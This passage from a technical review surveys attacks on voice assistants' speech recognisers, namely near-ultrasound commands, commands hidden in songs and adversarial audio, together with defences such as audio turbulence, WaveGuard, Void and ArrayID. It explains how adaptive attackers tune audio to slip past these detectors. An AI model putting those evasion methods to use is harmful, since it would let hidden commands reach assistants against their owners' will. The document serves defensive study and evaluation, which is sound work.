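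To check the effect on normal use, the researchers played audible wake phrases 100 times while an attack and the defence were both running, and reported no interference. This test is demanding in one respect, because the attacker's carrier shifts the disturbance into the speech range, where it could also interfere with the owner's voice. But wake phrases are short, and assistants recognise them more easily than other speech, so tests with longer commands, dictation and phone calls would better show the effect on daily use.

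The phone would play the 18 kHz signal all day, which may also bother children, who can hear tones that high. There is also no reason to expect the signal to stop a smoothly varying laser, because the beam has no ultrasonic carrier to shift the disturbance to a lower frequency. The researchers did not test laser or electromagnetic attacks.

### Near-ultrasound from the victim's own speaker

Xia and colleagues studied the iPhone 6 Plus because it had resisted their attack, NUIT. NUIT hides commands between 16 and 22 kHz, a range that most adults hear poorly or not at all but ordinary loudspeakers can play. The attacker needs no equipment near the victim because an app, website or video plays the sound through the victim's own speaker. A microphone on the same device or a nearby device then picks it up.

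In tests with the speaker and microphone on one device, NUIT delivered commands to 10 of 11 phones, computers and smart speakers. The minimum volume needed was between 70% and 80%, depending on the device. When the speaker and microphone were on separate devices, the range depended on the speaker. An iPhone XR reached most other devices only from a few centimetres away, but a Samsung television reached an LG phone from 4.6 metres.

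These frequencies are hard to filter out. A microphone that blocks everything above 20 kHz would still accept most of them, because they are part of the sound that microphones are supposed to record. Lowering the limit to 16 kHz would help only if the filter came before the amplifier. Some audio compression happens to filter the sound before it is played. MP3 files discard the highest frequencies, and NUIT commands stored as MP3 failed on every Siri device. They still worked on Google, Alexa and Cortana devices, whose wake phrases need a narrower range of frequencies.

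Xia and colleagues also argue that NUIT escapes detectors such as LipRead. It packs the voice into a narrower band than DolphinAttack does, and this changes the distortion in the recording from v² to

v² + v̂²

where v̂ is the voice with every frequency delayed by a quarter of a cycle. For a tone v = a·cos x, the delayed version is a·sin x, and the sum is a²·(cos²x + sin²x) = a². The second harmonic has vanished, and with it the lopsided waveform that LipRead measures. However, a² still rises and falls with the loudness of the voice, and this slow change is what LipRead looks for below 50 Hz. The formula therefore explains only half of the claim. The researchers compared spectrograms of "Hey Siri" and saw neither harmonics nor low-frequency energy in the NUIT version, but they do not report running LipRead on it.

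Their own defence uses the fact that the high-frequency original may still be in the recording. It splits the recording at 16 kHz into a low part s_b, which contains the apparent speech, and a high part s_p. It squares the high part, as the microphone did, and compares the result with the speech in windows of 40 milliseconds:

R = (1/T)·∫ s_b·s_p² dt

If the speech came from the high frequencies, the two match and R is large. When a person speaks, the high-frequency part contains no copy of the words and R stays near zero. The program reports an attack when the absolute value of R exceeds 0.55.

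The researchers tried this in simulation because no commercial assistant gave them the access they needed. They recorded wake phrases on an iPhone XR, 100 from a human voice 5 centimetres away and 200 from NUIT, and the program classified all 300 correctly. Because only 100 of the recordings were genuine, the false rejection rate could still be as high as 3.6%. All the recordings came from one phone at very short range. Xia and colleagues also assert that an attacker cannot reduce the similarity, but they did not test any attempt to do so.

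The method also needs a recording that still contains the high frequencies, and only one of the three devices in *Sirens' Whisper* provided one. A filter that removes these frequencies comes after the stage that creates the audible copy, so it can remove the evidence and leave the command intact.

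## Audio turbulence and WaveGuard

The detectors for ultrasound, laser and electromagnetic injection depend on marks that a signal picks up on its way through the microphone. A song altered to carry a command leaves no such marks, because it reaches the microphone as ordinary sound. However, the attacker's changes push the speech recogniser just far enough to output the chosen command, so a small disturbance may undo them. The same disturbance usually leaves the transcript of ordinary speech unchanged. A defender can therefore disturb incoming audio and check whether the transcript changes.

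### Why a small disturbance undoes the command

At each moment, a recogniser scores the possible letters and favours the one with the highest score. In clear speech, the right letter tends to score far higher than the others because developers train recognisers on many voices and on noisy recordings. An attacker has a reason to stop altering the audio as soon as the chosen letter scores highest, since larger changes are easier to hear.

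A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that added noise shifts the gap between the two leading letters by a random, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. If the right letter in ordinary speech leads by 3σ, the noise overturns it about 0.13% of the time. If the attacker's letter leads by only 0.5σ, the noise overturns it 31% of the time. The command "open the door" has 13 characters, counting spaces. If the errors are independent, the chances that all 13 survive are

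spoken command: 0.9987¹³ ≈ 0.98

hidden command: 0.69¹³ ≈ 0.008

In a real recogniser the errors are not independent, and the decoder repairs some of them from context, so the contrast is less extreme. In the model, an attacker can raise the lead of each chosen letter to 3σ by making larger changes, and the hidden command then survives as well as a spoken one.

### The 2016 filter

Carlini and colleagues had already used this fragility against obfuscated commands in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016). They expected a slight loss of quality to make such a command unintelligible, because a recogniser can barely transcribe it to begin with. Their filter randomly deletes samples from each recording before recognition. It does not flag attacks or compare transcripts.

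They tested it on Google's recogniser with 16,440 ordinary commands and 27,589 obfuscated ones. Without the filter, Google transcribed 41.74% of the obfuscated commands correctly. Keeping 80% of the samples cut that share to 7.49%, but accuracy on ordinary commands fell by 14.35%. Keeping 92% reduced accuracy on ordinary commands by only 1.06%, but Google still transcribed 26.60% of the obfuscated ones correctly. Carlini and colleagues preferred the 92% setting, although it let through almost two-thirds of the attacks that had worked without the filter.

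### Audio turbulence and audio squeezing

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs and proposed two defences against their own attack. Using Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, they made more than 200 altered songs from 26 originals and 12 commands. The attack always succeeded when Kaldi received these songs as files. They also made songs designed to work when played aloud, played them 1.5 metres from an iPhone 6S, and passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi. These succeeded 60% to 96% of the time, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. None of the 204 people who listened to the songs could make out a word of the commands.

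The first defence, audio turbulence, runs the recogniser twice, once on the incoming audio and once on the same audio with added noise. If the two transcripts differ at all, the defence reports an attack. The second, audio squeezing, makes the same comparison but lowers the sampling rate instead of adding noise. Yuan and colleagues tested both with the command "open the door" and measured how often the recogniser still recognised it after each change to the audio.

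| Defence | Setting | Songs fed in as files | Songs played over the air | Ordinary spoken command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio turbulence | Noise 15 decibels below the input | Almost never | Still very often | Still recognised |
| Audio squeezing | 0.7 of the original sampling rate | 0% | 8% | 91% |

Noise 15 decibels below the input has about one thirty-second of its power. A ratio of 0.7 turns 8,000 samples a second into 5,600.

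Audio turbulence stops songs that arrive as files, but a voice assistant in a living room mostly faces songs that arrive through the air. Audio squeezing handles both kinds much better, but it makes the recogniser misread some genuine commands, as the last column shows. When that happens, the command's two transcripts will usually differ and the defence will report an attack. At a 9% error rate, an owner who gives 20 commands a day would face almost two false alarms daily. Yuan and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and results for one command may not hold for commands with other sounds or lengths.

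### Why songs made for the air resist added noise

A loudspeaker adds electronic noise to whatever it plays, the room adds more, and the microphone distorts the result. An altered song that works as a file therefore usually fails through a loudspeaker. To get around this, Yuan and colleagues included random noise when computing the changes to the song, and looked for changes that still produced the command. Random noise that a defender adds later is much like the noise they designed the song to withstand.

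The changes are also much stronger in songs meant to be played over the air. In songs meant to be submitted as files, the changes were 14 to 18.6 decibels weaker than the music, or 1.4% to 4% of its power. Turbulence at 15 decibels has 3.2% of its input's power, so it is about as strong as those changes. In the over-the-air songs, the changes were only 1.3 to 1.7 decibels weaker than the music, or roughly 70% of its power, which makes them more than ten times as strong as the turbulence. A defender could turn up the noise, but that would eventually make genuine commands unintelligible too.

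People can hear changes of this size. On average, 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs made to be played over the air, against 15% to 28% for the songs meant to be fed to the recogniser as files. But they did not recognise the noise as an attack; 40% blamed it on the loudspeaker or something like a radio, and only about 2% thought it came from the song itself.

Audio squeezing works better against these songs because their makers had not prepared for it. Reducing the audio to 5,600 samples a second removes everything above 2,800 Hz. Speech stays mostly intelligible without those frequencies, but a command that depends on computed changes there is no longer recognized. Yuan and colleagues accounted for noise when computing their changes, but did not try accounting for the lower sampling rate. VRIFLE's designers later did, and their attack regained most of its success.

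### How WaveGuard compares two transcripts

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, developed the comparison into a general method. Let x be the incoming audio, g a transformation that alters it slightly, and C the speech recogniser. WaveGuard reports an attack when

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

where t is a threshold and CER is the character error rate between the two transcripts:

CER = edit distance ÷ length of the longer transcript

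The edit distance between two transcripts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other.

In one of the tests, an attacker had altered a recording of the sentence "this is no place for you" so that Lingvo, a Google recogniser, heard "hey google". After a transformation that rounds off the samples, Lingvo heard the original sentence again. To turn "hey google" into that sentence, five of its ten characters can stay, because h, the space, o, l and e occur in the same order in both. The other five need replacing. The sentence has 24 characters, so 14 more need inserting:

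edit distance = 5 + 14 = 19

CER = 19 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.79

The threshold for this transformation on Lingvo was 0.26, so WaveGuard reports an attack. If the transcript of an ordinary recording changed from "how is the weather" to "how is the wether", the edit distance would be 1 and the rate 1 ÷ 18, or about 0.06. WaveGuard would accept the recording, whereas audio turbulence would raise a false alarm because of the missing letter.

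Tolerating small differences also lets some attacks through. In another test, the hidden command was "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After the same rounding, Lingvo transcribed the audio as "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". Six edits in 43 characters give a rate of 0.14, which is below the threshold.

WaveGuard may also miss attacks that change only a few letters, because its formula measures differences in spelling rather than meaning. Suppose an attacker alters a recording of "turn the light off" so that the recogniser transcribes it as "turn the light on". Even if the transformation restores the original transcript perfectly, the two transcripts differ by only two edits in 18 characters, a rate of 0.11. Hussain and colleagues used thresholds from 0.26 to 0.48, so the attack would go undetected. Their tests would not have exposed this gap, because their target phrases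 had little in common with the original sentences.

### Five transformations

WaveGuard can use any of five transformations, each of which removes detail that a recogniser should not need.

Quantisation rounds every sample to one of a few levels. A 16-bit sample has 65,536 possible values, and rounding to 6 bits leaves 64 levels that are 1,024 apart. In one attack, no sample changed by more than 100. After rounding, little of the pattern the attacker computed is left, because a change of 100 is erased about nine times in ten and otherwise enlarged to a full step of 1,024.

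Resampling lowers the rate from 16,000 to 6,000 samples a second and then fills in the missing samples by interpolation. This resembles audio squeezing and removes frequencies above 3,000 Hz. Filtering, which is gentler, finds the centre of the recording's spectrum and reduces frequencies above 1.5 times that frequency or below a tenth of it. If the centre is at 1,000 Hz, frequencies from 100 to 1,500 Hz pass unchanged.

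Mel inversion reduces a recording to a mel spectrogram and then rebuilds the audio from it. The spectrogram gives the energy at each moment in 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as people perceive pitch. It leaves out phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle, so WaveGuard has to estimate a waveform that fits the bands. The rebuilt audio keeps the words, because the bands hold most of what a listener or recogniser needs, but loses the fine structure of the original wave. Hussain and colleagues found that errors in the estimated waveform were large enough to alter the mel features that some recognisers compute. Without those errors, an attacker's changes might reach such recognisers intact.

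Linear predictive coding uses a model of the human voice. It describes each sample as a weighted sum of the samples before it, plus a remainder:

x(n) = a₁·x(n−1) + a₂·x(n−2) + … + a₂₀·x(n−20) + e(n)

The weights a₁ to a₂₀ represent the shape of the throat and mouth, which turns a raw sound into a particular vowel or consonant. The remainder e represents the raw sound, either the buzz of the vocal folds or the hiss of breath. WaveGuard calculates the weights for each 25-millisecond window and replaces the remainder with random noise. For a hidden command to survive this, an attacker has to change the weights, and therefore the speech sounds themselves.

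All these transformations except filtering have an adjustable strength. If it is too low, the hidden command survives, and if it is too high, ordinary speech becomes garbled as well. Hussain and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each and kept the best.

### Detection when the attacker does not know the defence

Hussain and colleagues applied four published attacks to 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of speech. An attack by Carlini and Wagner makes DeepSpeech, Mozilla's recogniser, output a chosen phrase. Two attacks by Qin and colleagues do the same to Lingvo. One hides the changes beneath louder parts of the speech, and the other, a robust version, uses changes designed to work under simulated room acoustics. The fourth, a universal attack, adds the same disturbance to any recording to make DeepSpeech transcribe it wrongly, but does not control the resulting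 words. The table gives the share of altered and unaltered recordings that WaveGuard classified correctly.

| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Qin and colleagues, hidden | Qin and colleagues, robust | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
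| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

WaveGuard detects the universal attack least well because the attack's transcript is already a garbled version of the original sentence and may not change much when WaveGuard alters the audio and transcribes it again. This matters little for detecting hidden commands, since the universal attack cannot make an assistant carry out a specific command.

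The near-perfect scores are based on 100 genuine recordings, so the actual rate of false rejections could still be as high as 3.6%. They also depend on thresholds chosen for each transformation and recogniser using a separate set of recordings. With quantisation, for example, the best threshold was 0.44 for DeepSpeech but 0.26 for Lingvo. A company that changed its recogniser would have to set the threshold again.

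The result for the robust attack is limited evidence that WaveGuard solves the problem that defeated audio turbulence. The attack produced its exact target phrase in only 47% of the recordings, and Hussain and colleagues do not report how WaveGuard did on those alone. They also do not describe playing any audio through a loudspeaker. WaveGuard still plausibly copes better than audio turbulence, as audio squeezing does, because preparing a command for a noisy room does not protect it against resampling or having its waveform rebuilt.

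WaveGuard is easy to add to an existing system because it needs no new hardware or retraining of the recogniser, but it does need to run the recogniser a second time. On a server processor, DeepSpeech averaged 2.5 seconds per recording, while the transformations took between 0.001 and 0.78 seconds. If both runs happen at the same time, the transformation is the only extra delay, although the amount of computing still doubles.

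### When the attacker prepares for the transformation

An adaptive attacker who knows which transformation WaveGuard uses can look for changes that produce the same command before and after it:

C(x + δ) = C(g(x + δ)) = the attacker's command

The two transcripts then agree, so WaveGuard does not flag the audio. Hussain and colleagues ran this attack on DeepSpeech with full knowledge of the recogniser and the defence. They limited the change in any sample to 500, then raised the limit for the two transformations the attack had failed against.

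| Transformation | Average largest change | Loudness relative to the speech | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45 decibels | no detector |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 decibels | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 215 | −37 decibels | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 342 | −33 decibels | 0.31 |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | −29 decibels | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29 decibels | 0.97 |
| Linear predictive coding, higher limit | 2,167 | −17 decibels | 0.21 |
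| Mel inversion, higher limit | 2,461 | −15 decibels | 0.48 |

For comparison, background noise in a quiet room is about 31 decibels below a person talking. Filtering, quantisation and resampling all failed against changes quieter than that. The attacker needed barely larger changes to get past filtering than to fool a system with no defence. An AUC below 0.5 means the attacks' transcripts changed less than those of genuine speech.

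Mel inversion and linear predictive coding were much harder to defeat. The attacker needed changes more than six times as large as for resampling, and Hussain and colleagues conclude that these two defenses work because people would hear such changes. But people may hear a change without suspecting an attack. In the CommanderSong recordings made to be played over the air, the changes were less than 2 decibels weaker than the music, and most listeners who noticed the noise still did not suspect the song. The two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues measured average power in music and Hussain and colleagues measured peaks in speech. Even so, a change at −15 decibels could easily be mistaken for the sound of a poor loudspeaker. The WaveGuard study did not ask listeners what they heard in the altered recordings, so it is unclear how well the audibility of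 the changes would protect a device's owner.

The measured strength of a transformation also depends on how well the attacker calculates the way a small change in the input affects the transcript after the transformation. Hussain and colleagues first used a common shortcut that treats the transformation as if it did nothing. With linear predictive coding, WaveGuard detected every one of these attacks, even when the changes were louder than the speech. When they calculated the transformation's effect properly, the attack broke the same defence at −17 decibels. In one respect this attack was easier than it would be in practice, because they kept the random noise in the rebuilt speech the same every time and let the attacker know what it was.

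Making the attack louder does not help an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Attacks computed against DeepSpeech alone did not get past mel inversion or linear predictive coding even at −5 decibels, and WaveGuard classified at least 97% of recordings correctly. The later section on AudioHijack covers how well WaveGuard works on audio-language models, which take sound directly as input.

An earlier defence, tested less thoroughly against adaptive attacks, was later broken. In 2019 Yang and colleagues proposed transcribing the first part of a recording on its own and comparing the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two should match in ordinary speech, but a hidden command often depends on the whole recording. The defence held against the adaptive attacks that Yang and colleagues tried. According to Hussain and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues fooled it every time in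 2020 by designing attack audio for several possible cutting points at once, which required very little extra change to the audio.

### Adaptive attacks in later studies

The broadest later test of these transformations concerns speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking regardless of the words. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tried 22 transformations, including audio turbulence and a lower sampling rate. They measured how often the system still named the right speaker after a transformation was applied and did not compare outputs to detect an attack, so their percentages are not detection rates.

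When attackers did not know about the defence, audio turbulence worked better than a lower sampling rate, the reverse of the CommanderSong result. Several strong attacks cut the system's accuracy to 0%. Against one group of these, audio turbulence restored accuracy to between 76% and 81%, while a lower sampling rate restored it to at most 0.3%. Audio turbulence also reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings from 99.8% to 89.2%. This does not overturn the CommanderSong result, because the attacks were different and a voice's identity depends on different details of the sound than its words do. But it shows that a transformation's success against one attack on one kind of system is a poor guide to how well it will work against other attacks or systems.

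Most of the transformations became ineffective when the attacker knew the defence. Audio turbulence adds new random noise each time, but an attacker with full access to the system can average over many draws to find a change that works on most of them. Chen and colleagues got past audio turbulence in this way. Attackers who could only send in recordings and observe the answers had more trouble, because the noise made the answers an unreliable guide to the next adjustment. Audio turbulence remained effective against two of the three attacks of this type. This is somewhat reassuring for commercial assistants, whose neural networks are usually secret.

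MP3 compression at a constant bit rate, meaning a fixed amount of data per second, resisted attackers who used the shortcut that had failed against linear predictive coding, but compression at a variable bit rate did not. Chen and colleagues explain that variable-rate MP3 alters the audio so little that treating the audio as unchanged is nearly correct. They expect a better approximation to defeat constant-rate MP3 too. For speech recognition, they cite an earlier study in which attackers made audio that survived MP3 compression, but with about 15 decibels more distortion.

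Chen and colleagues also combined transformations with adversarial training, which trains a system on attacks so that it learns to resist them. In a test with 251 speakers, adversarial training alone gave 58.2% accuracy against one adaptive attack. Adding audio turbulence raised this to 61.1%, but lowering the sampling rate instead reduced it to 51.4%. Adding a new transformation that randomly groups and averages the features computed from the sound raised it to 93.7%. This gain may not carry over to speech recognition, because averaging neighbouring moments could blur the words, which a speaker-recognition system does not need.

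The 2024 VRIFLE tests agree with the WaveGuard results for speech recognition itself. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, object that such signal processing also damages genuine audio, and that researchers haven't tested it enough against adaptive attackers.

Guo and colleagues propose catching attackers earlier, while they are still preparing the attack. An attacker without access to a recogniser's network may have to send the recogniser many slightly different versions of a recording before one works. Their program stores recent queries and compares each new one with them using an audio fingerprint, a summary of a recording's strongest frequencies that small changes hardly affect. It identified more than 90% of the attack attempts on average. A company that runs a recogniser online could use the program together with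 WaveGuard. The program offers no protection if the attacker develops the recording on a private copy of the network or on a similar recogniser, because the company then receives no queries until the attack itself.

### Why ultrasonic commands probably pass the test

None of these studies tested audio turbulence or WaveGuard on a complete command sent by ultrasound, so the conclusions below are inferred from how the attack works.

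The recogniser transcribes the microphone's copy of the command like any other speech, and the correct letters score far higher than the alternatives, as usual. Yuan and colleagues point out that this kind of attack exploits the microphone hardware rather than a weakness of the neural network. The recording therefore contains no finely tuned changes that noise or resampling could disrupt. If the transcript is "open the door" both before and after the transformation, the character error rate is 0 and WaveGuard accepts the command.

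A weak or badly distorted ultrasonic command might fail the test because its words are already hard to recognise. An owner speaking softly in a noisy kitchen is also hard to recognise, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would reject the owner too. The attacker could then pass the test by moving closer or using more power.

VRIFLE is probably an exception, because the ultrasound signal it sends is a computed disturbance. Whenever a lower sampling rate stopped the attack, the transcript must have changed, so comparing the transcripts at the two rates should have detected it. Once the attackers had prepared for the lower rate, the two transcripts would usually have matched.

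The reasoning about complete ultrasonic commands applies equally to commands sent by laser, recordings of the owner and good synthetic speech, because in each case the recogniser receives clear words that do not depend on fragile changes to the audio.

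## Telling a live voice from a loudspeaker with Void and ArrayID

Audio turbulence and WaveGuard would probably accept a clear recording of the owner's voice. A liveness check tests whether the sound came from a person speaking now or from a loudspeaker, whatever the words are.

One such test could stop many kinds of attack without working out how the attacker made the command, because nearly all of them need a loudspeaker. Attackers use one to play an altered song, an obfuscated command, a recording of the owner or synthetic speech, and DolphinAttack uses an ultrasonic one. Laser and electromagnetic injection are exceptions because they use no loudspeaker. The test would also miss a stranger who calls to the assistant through an open window, because the voice is live, so stopping the stranger requires speaker recognition.

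Void and ArrayID use only the sound the device already records, while some other liveness checks need a second sensor, such as a motion sensor on the user's body.

### How a loudspeaker changes a voice

*Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) compared live speech with the same speech played through loudspeakers. In one live recording, about 70% of the power lay below 1 kHz. A smartphone's loudspeaker spread the power more evenly across frequencies, with 70% of it below about 4 kHz.

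Part of the reason is that a phone's loudspeaker is too small to move much air at low frequencies, so it reproduces the strongest part of a voice weakly. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that cheap hardware boosts some frequency ranges because its makers favour volume over accuracy.

Larger loudspeakers reproduce the overall slope of the spectrum much better. For these, the researchers looked at the peaks below 2 kHz, where a live voice tends to have several and a loudspeaker often has only one. They counted an average of 2.6 strong peaks in live recordings and 1.7 in recordings from standalone loudspeakers, but the standard deviations were 3.0 and 1.3, so the number of peaks is weak evidence about any single recording.

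### How Void measures the spectrum

Void cuts a command into overlapping frames of about 23 milliseconds and measures the power at each frequency in each frame. It then adds up the power at each frequency over the whole command and groups neighbouring frequencies into bands about 108 Hz wide.

To measure how evenly the power is spread, Void divides each band's power by the total and keeps a running sum, starting from the lowest band:

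c₁ = p₁, c₂ = p₁ + p₂, c₃ = p₁ + p₂ + p₃, …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the power in each band. The invented example below uses five wide bands.

| Frequency band | Live voice: share | Live voice: running sum | Phone loudspeaker: share | Phone loudspeaker: running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 kHz | 70% | 70% | 25% | 25% |
| 1–2 kHz | 15% | 85% | 20% | 45% |
| 2–3 kHz | 8% | 93% | 20% | 65% |
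| 3–4 kHz | 4% | 97% | 20% | 85% |
| 4–5 kHz | 3% | 100% | 15% | 100% |

The loudspeaker's running sum climbs almost in a straight line, while the live voice's rises steeply and then flattens. To measure this difference, Void computes the correlation between the running sum and a straight line, which is 0.95 for the live voice in this example and 0.999 for the loudspeaker. It also fits a quadratic curve to the sum and records how strongly the curve bends.

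Ahmed and colleagues calculated both numbers for 400 live recordings and 400 from phone loudspeakers. The correlation averaged 0.76 for live voices and 0.85 for loudspeakers. The bend averaged 48 for live voices and 10 for loudspeakers, with a standard deviation of about 7 in each group, so it separated the two groups almost completely.

Void combines these two numbers with three other groups of features. The table gives the equal error rate of each group on its own, measured on a public collection of recordings.

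| Feature group | What it describes | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency power | Power in each of the 48 bands up to about 5 kHz | 19.4% |
| Linearity | Straightness and bend of the running sum | 30.9% |
| Peaks | Number and position of strong peaks, and a smooth curve fitted to the 48 bands | 21.5% |
| Linear prediction | Overall shape of the spectrum, from a model like the one in WaveGuard | 23.0% |
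| All four | | 11.6% |

Linearity has the clearest physical explanation, but it did worst on this collection, probably because the collection includes many loudspeakers better than those in phones. The paper gives a total of 97 numbers per command but lists only about 72.

A support vector machine then classifies the command. With a flat decision boundary, its equal error rate on the public collection was 15.8%, so Ahmed and colleagues chose a curved boundary, which reduced the rate to 11.6%.

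Void uses much less time and memory than competing neural networks. On a server, it took an average of 0.035 seconds per command and used 2 megabytes of memory. A network from the best system in a 2017 competition took 0.27 seconds and 304 megabytes, but had a lower equal error rate than Void, at 7.4%. Speech engineers at a large company had told the researchers that they rarely consider anything that adds 0.1 seconds or more.

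The same engineers asked for an equal error rate of about 10% or less. Void met this only when combined with a second simple classifier, which used features that recognisers compute anyway. Together they had an error rate of 8.7% and took about 0.06 seconds. A 10% limit is lenient, since at that rate an owner who gives 20 commands a day would have two of them wrongly blocked.

### Why Void's error rate rose from 0.3% to 11.6%

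Ahmed and colleagues recorded 120 people and played the recordings through 15 loudspeakers, which gave 10,209 live samples and 244,964 replayed ones. Void had an equal error rate of 0.3% on these samples. Its rate was 11.6% on the 13,306 test samples of ASVspoof 2017, a public collection of 18,030 samples from a competition to detect replayed speech.

The two tests differ in whether Void was tested on people who were also in its training data. For their own recordings, the researchers divided the samples at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, so the same people and loudspeakers appeared in both training and testing. In ASVspoof, the 24 people in the test portion do not appear in the training data.

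In another experiment, the researchers trained Void on the voices of 20 men and one brand of loudspeaker, then tested it on other people and other loudspeakers.

| Test recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| New men, same loudspeaker | 0.04% |
| New women, same loudspeaker | 1.9% |
| New men, new loudspeakers | 3.1% |
| New women, new loudspeakers | 4.8% |

Changing only the loudspeaker raised the rate from 0.04% to 3.1%. Training on a wider range of voices and loudspeakers should help, but no training set will include every loudspeaker an attacker might use.

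ASVspoof also contains attacks that are harder to detect. Twelve of its 26 playback devices are professional equipment, including studio monitors, which are loudspeakers designed to alter sound as little as possible. Void detected 95.1% of replays through a Behringer monitor and 92.7% through a Dynaudio, but only about 81% (160 of 198) through a Genelec 6010A. The Genelec's spectrum had peaks below 2 kHz much like those of a live voice. ASVspoof's recordings are also sampled 16,000 times a second, so they contain nothing above 8 kHz, while Void normally uses frequencies up to about 15 kHz.

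The first collection may have been easy. Ahmed and colleagues recorded every live voice on one of two phone models but used 12 devices to record the replays, so Void could have learned some differences between microphones. They also built their own version of a large neural network that Tom and colleagues had published in 2018. The network made no errors on their recordings but had an equal error rate of 23% on ASVspoof. Because two such different detectors both did almost perfectly on the first collection and far worse on ASVspoof, the first result is weak evidence of how well they would work in a home.

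Even the 0.3% depends on a carefully chosen threshold. A footnote reports 95.8% precision and 85.2% recall on the same recordings but doesn't name the positive class. These figures make sense only if live voices are the positive class, because otherwise Void would have blocked about nine in ten genuine commands. If so, Void blocked almost 15% of genuine commands at the footnote's threshold, or about three of the 20 an owner gives each day.

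Ahmed and colleagues expect fewer interruptions for most people who use a phone assistant. They cite a study in which about 90% of these users gave fewer than 20 commands a month, so a 5% false rejection rate would block at most about one of their commands a month.

### Void's results on other attacks

For the next tests, the researchers trained Void on all their own live and replayed recordings, which included no ultrasonic, obfuscated or synthetic commands.

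| Attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated commands | 1,250 | 99.7% |
| Ultrasonic commands | 311 | 100% |
| Synthetic speech | 15,446 | 90.2% |
| Equalised replays, first method | 350 | 89.1% |
| Equalised replays, second method | 430 | 86.3% |
| Replays while two people chat nearby | 3,600 | 98.2% |

The results for obfuscated and ultrasonic commands are good evidence that one liveness check can cover several attacks. Obfuscation adds noise across the spectrum, which makes the running sum even straighter than a phone loudspeaker does. The ultrasonic result is narrow, though, because every command came from one ultrasonic loudspeaker with a 21 kHz carrier, and the distortion varies with both the carrier and the device. The researchers also compressed these recordings but not the training recordings, so Void may have reacted partly to the compression.

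The synthetic speech came from four loudspeakers that were also in the training data. Void had caught more than 99% of replays through at least three of them but missed almost one in ten synthetic commands. Its features must therefore depend on the voice as well as the loudspeaker. Ahmed and colleagues call the result for synthetic speech preliminary because they trained their speech synthesiser on only one collection of voice samples.

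An attacker who knows Void's features can use equalisation, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, to give a replay the spectrum of a live voice. The researchers equalised ASVspoof recordings by hand in two ways, and Void still caught most of them. They argue that loudspeakers add low-frequency distortion that an attacker cannot easily control. But they do not describe playing the edited files through a loudspeaker, and they did not use a program to search for the best settings. They accept that an attacker who used the classifier's gradients might defeat Void.

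In the last test, two men talked continuously near the microphones during each replay. The researchers kept only recordings in which Google's software recognised the replayed command, so the replay was probably the clearer voice in most of them. VRIFLE also mixes an attack with live speech, but the owner's voice dominates in that mix, and nobody has tested Void on it.

None of these six tests included genuine commands, so the detection rates do not measure how often Void would block the owner. A larger test in an office building, where Void detected 96.2% of 119,996 replays in conditions new to it, also included no genuine commands.

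### ArrayID's array fingerprint

Equalising a recording affects the sound at every microphone in the same way, so a detector that compares microphones might resist equalisation better than Void, which needs only one. Meng and colleagues built such a detector, ArrayID, in 2022, using the ring of microphones on top of many smart speakers. EarArray also compares microphones, but the comparison is harder for ArrayID because audible sound reaches every microphone at nearly the same strength.

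Let s be the sound leaving the source and d_k the distance to microphone k. Meng and colleagues model the signal at that microphone as

y_k = C·e^(−α·d_k)·s

where C is a constant and α describes how fast the air absorbs the sound. Taking logarithms gives

ln y_k = ln(C·s) − α·d_k

The first term is the same for every microphone, so it has no effect on the standard deviation across them. What remains is the array fingerprint:

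fingerprint = α·σ_d

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the distances. When the user moves, every distance changes, but on a circular array σ_d hardly does. For a source at distance L and a ring of radius r,

d_k ≈ L − r·cos φ_k

where φ_k is the microphone's angle from the direction of the source. With three or more evenly spaced microphones, cos²φ_k averages ½ whichever way the array faces, so σ_d is always about r/√2.

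If six microphones sit on a ring of radius 5 centimetres, with the user 2 metres from its centre and one microphone pointing straight at the user, their distances from the user are 195, 197.5, 202.5, 205, 202.5 and 197.5 centimetres. If the user walks 30 degrees around the ring, the distances become 195.7, 200.1, 204.3, 204.3, 200.1 and 195.7 centimetres. Their standard deviation, σ_d, is 3.5 centimetres both times. With only two microphones, σ_d would depend on the user's direction and fall to zero when both were equally far from the user. In a simulation with sources 1 to 3 metres away, Meng and colleagues found that σ_d varied by less than a thousandth of a centimetre for six microphones.

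This explains why the fingerprint is steady, but not why it should differ between a person and a loudspeaker. In the formula, α depends on the air and the frequency, so a mouth and a loudspeaker in the same place would have the same fingerprint. Over the width of a smart speaker, the air also absorbs too little audible sound to measure. Meng and colleagues simplified the model by treating each source as a single point. They later attribute the difference to real mouths and loudspeakers, which are not points, sending out sound in different patterns. That is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from their recordings, not the model.

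### From the fingerprint to a decision

ArrayID divides the spectrum below 5 kHz into 100 bands and the command into 20 stretches of time. For each band in each stretch, it calculates the standard deviation across the microphones. It then averages over time, smooths the result and reduces it to 40 numbers.

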